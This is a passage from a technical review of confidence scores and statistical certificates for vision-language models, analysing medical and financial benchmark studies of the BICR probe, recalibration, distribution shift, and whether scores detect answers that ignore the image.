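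Too few labels may explain part of this failure on SLAKE. The study's bound is slightly stricter than the exact binomial one, and needs 168 error-free answers at a 5% tolerance instead of 149. The fixed threshold of 0.8 accepted 15.4% of Qwen's answers, and 2.5% of those were wrong. If 2.5% is the true error rate, certifying that threshold would take about 850 accepted answers, which means labelling more than 5,000 questions. SLAKE's labelled half has 1,047. But on GMAI-MMBench, 10,878 labelled questions weren't enough either, so the main limit there is probably the models and their scores.

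### Counting answers, questions or images

A certificate can also be wrong because the user counts the same evidence several times. Suppose 35 correct answers about financial figures all concern the same three charts. A model that can read those charts will probably answer most questions about them correctly, so the 35 answers are much weaker evidence about other charts than 35 answers about different charts would be.

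The medical study has this problem when it combines models, because all five answer the same questions and often fail on the same ones. Treating every answer as independent would certify 26.9% of SLAKE answers with BICR. Treating each question as one observation, however many models answered it, certifies only 6.0%. On the test questions, the average error rate per question was 20.9% with the looser threshold and 9.1% with the stricter one. The looser threshold's error rate is only 0.9 points over the tolerance, which could be chance, but its guarantee doesn't hold because the calculation assumes the answers are independent and they aren't.

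Even the questions in SLAKE aren't independent, because 2,094 of them concern only 180 images. The researchers split the data by question, and every image in the test set also appears in the labelled half. Their certificates, including the single-model ones for about half of SLAKE, therefore cover new questions about the same images, whereas a hospital would mostly ask about new patients. When the researchers counted each image as one observation, no transferred score certified anything for the five models together. The retrained BICR still certified 30.6%, down from 37.6% when they counted each question.

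Under the same rule, the bank should sample and count whole charts if its analysts ask six questions about each one, as in FinChart-Bench. If one publisher uses the same layout in every chart, even the chart count may overstate the number of independent examples.

### Recalibrating the score with local labels

Many users with a few labels recalibrate instead, which means converting each score into a more realistic probability. Platt scaling does this by fitting two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to labelled answers:

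$$c' = \sigma(a\,c + b).$$

Isotonic regression fits a more flexible curve that never decreases. Both methods keep the order of the answers, apart from possible ties, so they can't improve the ranking.

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), Byun, Corbeil and colleagues tested recalibration on eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters and three datasets of medical images. Platt scaling reduced the average ECE of the mid-sized models' self-rated confidence on open questions from 0.419 to 0.042. No change of prompt reduced it nearly as much. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC on these questions was 0.710 before and after scaling.

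To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added new information. They had the model answer each question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered one, and calculated a hallucination score $h$ from the differences. They then fitted

$$c' = \sigma(a\,c + b\,h + d).$$

Qwen's AUROC on the open questions rose to 0.771, and the average gain across all models and question types was 5.3 points. On questions with a fixed set of answers, results were inconsistent. About 100 to 200 labelled answers were enough to fit the three numbers, far fewer than the medical study needed to retrain a probe and certify its threshold.

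The two label counts aren't directly comparable, though, because a fitted curve comes with no guaranteed bound on how far off the new probabilities might be. If a hospital wants a bound, it needs further labels that it didn't use for the fit.

For a single model, recalibrating before certification uses up labels and doesn't change how its answers are ranked. Recalibration helps when several models share a threshold. On SLAKE with 1,000 labels, Khanmohammadi and colleagues used half to fit a separate Platt curve for each of five models. BICR's certified coverage across the five rose from 6.8% to 15.0%, still far below the 37.6% from retraining.

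### When a certificate lapses

A certificate applies to one model, one score and one source of questions. It no longer holds if the vendor updates the model, the hospital buys a new scanner, or doctors start asking different kinds of questions. Such a change may not be visible in the scores, just as the difference between the two hospitals with identical X-rays is not.

Small changes in the data can break a guarantee. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a threshold certified on English requests to keep accuracy at 95% did so in only 8 of 51 other language settings. Ordinary typing errors also broke guarantees that held on clean text. On about 3,000 new items from outside the original dataset, the guarantees of methods with a statistical bound held in four of six cases, and Learn-then-Test was among those that failed. These are text models, but a bank that starts receiving phone photographs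 of charts instead of clean files could have the same problem.

A guarantee can also fail when the mix of familiar questions changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested language models after a shift towards harder questions. A single guarantee for all questions failed in 31% to 39% of trials, while separate guarantees for easy and hard questions stayed at or near the limit. Separate guarantees protect against a change in the mix, but each needs its own labels, and the system may answer far fewer questions.

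Monitoring may not detect the problem in time. Priye and colleagues simulated shifts that changed which answers were correct without changing the inputs. A monitor that checked up to 2,000 answers detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time. After a 5% shift, recalibrating with new labels restored the guaranteed accuracy but roughly halved coverage, and after a 10% shift the recalibrated system accepted no answers. A hospital should therefore label a fresh random sample on a regular schedule, without waiting for an alarm, and certify a new threshold each time.

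## Whether a score notices that the image was ignored

A probe that responds to whether the model used the image might keep working when the questions change, whereas one that only recognises which kinds of question the model gets right may fail. An answer made without using the image is suspect on any subject.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained BICR with black images so that its confidence scores would reflect whether the model used the image. Three of their studies test whether this works, and the results seem to conflict. In the VLCB and finance studies, BICR's scores usually have the smallest error on answers that stay the same when the image changes. In the medical study, neither BICR nor any other trained probe gives those answers lower confidence than the rest.

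### What counts as ignoring the image

All three studies run the model again with the same question and an unrelated image. If the answer stays the same, they treat it as image-invariant, which suggests that the model didn't need the image to produce it. The tests differ in how they define "the same" and in what they compare.

| | VLCB | Finance study | Medical study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | one random image from the benchmark's sources | one random image | three everyday photographs, one at a time |
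| Answer counts as unchanged if | its first token is the same | its first token is the same | its full text is the same all three times |
| Comparison | Brier scores of different estimators on image-invariant answers | Brier scores of different estimators on image-invariant answers | each estimator's mean confidence on image-invariant answers and on all others |

A first token that stays the same when the image is replaced is weak evidence that the model ignored the image. A model that uses the image will answer "no" both times if it is asked whether there is a spoon in two photographs without spoons. Sentences about different images can also start with the same word. Some matches happen by chance. If a model picks at random among four options, a single replacement image will give the original answer a quarter of the time, but three in a row will do so only once in 64.

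Far fewer answers count as image-invariant under the medical study's stricter rule. In VLCB, 62.9% of DeepSeek-VL2's answers and 30.3% of Gemma-3-27B's were image-invariant. In the medical study, which used 5,000 questions from GMAI-MMBench, 199 of DeepSeek-VL2's answers (4%) and 5 of Gemma's met the stricter rule. The two studies also used different questions, but the difference in definition probably explains much of the gap.

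Even the strict rule covers only what the model writes. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) points out that an answer can stay the same even though the model's internal support for it has weakened substantially. A changed answer also doesn't mean that the model detected a problem. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B received wrong images from the same domain as the right ones. It gave a different answer in 87% of 500 cases but switched to declining in only 1%. With a black image, it still answered 73% of the time.

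### Low error without lower confidence

In VLCB, Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared BICR with seven other estimators on each of the five models, using only image-invariant answers. BICR had a significantly lower Brier score in 31 of the 35 comparisons. The other four were all on Gemma, where three probes did slightly better than BICR and one did about as well. The researchers conclude that BICR's advantage is concentrated on the answers its black-image training targets.

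Their own scores don't support that conclusion. The table shows how much lower BICR's Brier score was than those of the other trained probes, averaged over the five models.

| Probe | BICR's lead, all answers | BICR's lead, image-invariant answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(I Know) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| InternalInspector | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| SAPLMA | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| CCPS | 0.087 | 0.051 |

The two columns combine training runs in slightly different ways, so small differences between them mean little. But BICR's lead is clearly no larger on image-invariant answers than on answers in general.

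Qwen3-VL-8B got 73.5% of its image-invariant answers right and 65.9% of the rest, so a calibrated score would be about 8 points higher on the image-invariant ones. Many of those questions probably have a standard answer, like the color of a banana. Since confidence shouldn't be low on image-invariant answers, the researchers compared Brier scores instead of checking whether confidence fell.

The most dangerous errors are image-invariant answers that were wrong even though the model gave the first token a probability above 0.8. BICR had the lowest mean confidence on these errors for four of the five models. On Qwen, it averaged 0.49, compared with 0.67 for P(I Know). These low scores would be useful to a bank, but they aren't good evidence that BICR detects image use. BICR's scores are lower in general, averaging 0.69 on all of Qwen's image-invariant answers compared with 0.81 for P(I Know),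 which accounts for more than half of the gap. BICR might also give low scores to confident errors where the image did affect the answer, but that comparison is missing.

The finance study repeated the Brier comparison. BICR did significantly better than all six other estimators on FinMME and on the English MME-Finance questions, and better than five of the six on the Chinese ones. On FinChart-Bench, it had no clear advantage over the best of the others. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that BICR is the only estimator that lowers its confidence when a model answers without using the figure. But they report its mean confidence only for image-invariant answers, so the study doesn't show that it was lower on those answers than on others.

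The published figures do put a limit on any such drop. Mean confidence $\bar{c}$ can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE:

$$\bar{c} \leq \mathrm{acc} + \mathrm{ECE}.$$

On FinMME, accuracy is 41.8% and BICR's ECE is 8.6 points, so BICR's mean confidence over all answers is at most 50.4%. The next table gives this upper limit for all four datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, image-invariant | BICR's mean confidence, all answers | BICR's mean confidence, image-invariant |
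| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinMME | 41.8% | 42% | at most 50.4% | 49.2% |
| MME-Finance, English | 44.8% | 45% | at most 58.6% | 52.9% |
| MME-Finance, Chinese | 34.5% | 27% | at most 48.2% | 47.6% |
| FinChart-Bench | 60.8% | 61% | at most 75.7% | 65.4% |

About a quarter of the FinMME answers are image-invariant, so BICR's mean confidence on them can be at most 1.6 points lower than on the other answers. A calibrated score need not be any lower on them, since they were as accurate as the rest.

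The Chinese questions are a better test. Accuracy was 27% on the image-invariant answers and about 39% on the others, so a calibrated score would have been about 12 points lower on the image-invariant answers. BICR's score was at most 1 point lower. For the other two datasets, the limit on this difference is too loose to support a conclusion.

BICR's low Brier scores on these answers also come mostly from its moderate confidence. On FinMME's image-invariant answers, a constant score of 0.492 would have a Brier score of 0.249, compared with 0.235 for BICR and 0.345 for P(True). The constant would therefore achieve most of BICR's improvement over P(True). On the English and Chinese questions, a constant 0.5 would again have beaten all seven estimators, although a constant can't reflect whether the model used the image.

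The researchers explain the FinChart-Bench result by saying that the model can answer most of the image-invariant questions from the text alone, since 61% of those answers are correct. However, 60.8% of all FinChart-Bench answers are correct, so the image-invariant questions don't seem any easier. The dataset's true/false questions may explain the result better, because the first token of an answer to these will often match by chance.

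### Comparing confidence directly

In the medical study, Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how much lower each estimator's mean confidence was on image-invariant answers than on the others. They calculated this difference for each model and averaged it over four models, leaving out Gemma, which had only five image-invariant answers. The image-invariant answers were 1.71 points less accurate, so a calibrated score should have been lower by that much. A negative number in the table means that confidence was higher on image-invariant answers.

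| Estimator | Drop in confidence, points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 1.36 | 0.62 to 2.09 |
| Prompt ensemble | −0.70 | −1.02 to −0.35 |
| BICR | −0.72 | −1.65 to 0.20 |
| CCPS | −0.78 | −1.77 to 0.24 |
| InternalInspector | −2.02 | −2.49 to −1.50 |
| SAPLMA | −2.04 | −2.80 to −1.26 |
| Self-rated confidence | −2.32 | −3.13 to −1.48 |
| Token entropy | −3.39 | −3.66 to −3.11 |
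| Token log-probability | −5.58 | −6.02 to −5.10 |

Only P(True) was significantly less confident in image-invariant answers. Retraining two of the probes on medical questions didn't help. BICR's average drop in confidence became −1.40 and InternalInspector's −0.37, and neither had a significant positive drop in any of the five samples of labelled questions.

This doesn't contradict the Brier results. On image-invariant answers, BICR's scores can be closer to the truth than another estimator's without being lower than BICR's scores on other answers, as on FinMME. The VLCB and finance tests compare estimators on one group of answers. Only the medical test, which compares one estimator's scores on two groups of answers, could show that confidence falls when the model ignores the image.

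With only 199 to 1,106 image-invariant answers per model, though, the 1.71-point accuracy gap has a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 4 points, so it isn't certain that confidence should have dropped at all. Including Gemma's five answers changes P(True)'s result to −0.44, with an interval from −6.3 to 8.0. P(True) may simply be tracking correctness, since any score that did so would drop by about the accuracy gap.

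The test couldn't work on SLAKE, where only 2.5% of answers were image-invariant. Those answers were about 13 percentage points more accurate than the rest, so a good confidence score should have been higher for them.

### What models lose with a blank image

The models often use the medical images. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also replaced each image with a black one of the same size and had the judge grade the new answers. Of the answers that had been correct with the real image, 60.9% became wrong. For open-ended questions in SLAKE and PathVQA, the figure was 82.4%.

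The two results are consistent because they concern different answers. The blank-image test shows that most correct answers depend on the image, while the replacement test isolates the minority that don't change when the image is replaced. A model can therefore use the image for most answers even if its confidence score doesn't reveal when the image was ignored.

Some of the answers that stay correct when the image is blank are probably lucky guesses. On GMAI-MMBench, accuracy with a blank image was 26.0%, close to the 23.8% expected from chance. Yet 39% of the originally correct answers stayed correct, more than random guessing would produce. For some questions, the models seem to choose the same option with or without the image, and that option is sometimes right.

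Scores read from a model's outputs can also be insensitive to the image. In *LookBack*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two models write 25 candidate answers to each question and picked the one with the highest confidence, based on the token probabilities. When they recalculated the confidence without the image, the same candidate came first in 36% to 64% of cases, compared with 4% for a random pick. However, the models had seen the image when they wrote the candidates, so the text already contained some information from it.

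Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four open models to classify mammograms and rate their confidence. The ratings didn't fall when the researchers replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank image, or removed it. But the models got little from the real mammograms either, so their confidence was already unjustified and there was little reason to expect it to fall. On one set, the best model chose the right diagnostic category 42.4% of the time, while always choosing the most common category would have been right 59.4% of the time.

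Calibration may depend on having some image in the input, regardless of how much information it adds. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), replacing the image with a detailed text description raised LLaVA's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.088 to 0.254. Generating a new image from the description partly restored calibration, although the new image could hardly contain more information about the original than the description did.

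### How much the question alone predicts

To measure how much a probe could gain just by recognising kinds of question, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a classifier on the words of each question and the dataset's descriptive labels. It had no access to the image, the answer or the model's hidden states. It used the same medical labels and split as the retrained BICR probe. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, then the certified coverage for all five models together at a 20% error tolerance.

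| Score | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PathVQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BICR, trained on photographs | 0.695, 6.8% | 0.627, 0.4% | 0.589, 0% |
| Question text | 0.786, 13.3% | 0.688, 0% | 0.782, 0% |
| Question text and BICR trained on photographs | 0.813, 29.2% | 0.705, 0% | 0.795, 1.0% |
| BICR, retrained on medical labels | 0.835, 37.6% | 0.723, 9.3% | 0.831, 11.4% |

A classifier given only the question text ranked answers better than the transferred BICR probe on all three datasets. The comparison is unfair because the classifier was trained on medical labels and the probe was not. Still, it shows that a hospital with such labels could get a better ranking than the probe's without using the images.

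The retrained probe is a fairer comparison for the text classifier, whose AUROC gain over 0.5 was about 85% of the probe's on each dataset. The question alone is therefore enough to achieve most of the retrained probe's ranking performance, but not its certificates. Knowing which kinds of question a model usually gets right helps to rank all its answers, but a certificate needs a group of answers with very few errors, and most kinds of question probably include too many.

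The text classifier's success on SLAKE also depends partly on repeated images. When the researchers counted each image as one observation, the combination of question text and transferred BICR fell from 29.2% to 16.3%, nearly twice the retrained probe's drop.

The benefit of retraining varies between probes. For InternalInspector on SLAKE, adding the question text to the transferred score certified 24.1%, more than the 18.4% certified by retraining the probe. Reporting only the improvement from retraining would have left out this simpler option.

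Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, make the same separation for text models. They subtract the performance of a predictor that has only question information from that of the full predictor, and attribute the remainder to the model itself. They found that a model's error rate on a set of factual questions differed greatly between subjects, so a probe could do well by recognising the subject. A probe that relies on this would not help decide which of two history answers is more likely to be correct.

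The control separates out knowledge about kinds of question, but it doesn't isolate image use. Whatever the retrained BICR probe adds beyond the question text could come from detecting whether the model used the image, from recognising blurry scans, or from signs that the model can't recall a disease. The medical replacement test doesn't support the image-use explanation, since the retrained probe was no less confident in image-invariant answers.

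### Image use is a poor substitute for correctness

Even a perfect detector of image use might be a weak confidence score, because a model can rely heavily on the image when a question is hard and still get it wrong. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured image use without a probe, by blurring the part of the image that a question asks about and recording how much the next-token probabilities changed. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of questions where blurring had the least effect and on none of the fifth where it had the most. The pattern reversed on MMVP, a test of basic visual features, where the error rate was 15% in the least affected fifth and 25% in the most affected.

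Sensitivity to blurring, used as a confidence score, usually had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.60 on three tests of perception. It did much better on some reasoning questions, reaching 0.87 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on science and technology, but that figure comes from only 46 questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC on maths questions was 0.29, so the answers that depended most on the image were more often wrong. Across 18 combinations of model and perception test, the best score was the model's output probability in ten, a mixture of signals in seven, and sensitivity to the image alone in one.

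Zhang also found that different models tend to be insensitive to the image on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between models. Image use therefore depends partly on the question, and a probe that seems to detect it may only have learned which questions don't need an image. Image use may transfer better than knowledge of question types, but only if a probe can learn one without the other.

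A bank can test whether an answer depends on the chart by asking the same question about several unrelated charts. This takes a few extra runs per question and works on closed models. If the answer never changes, an analyst should review it, even when the confidence score is high.
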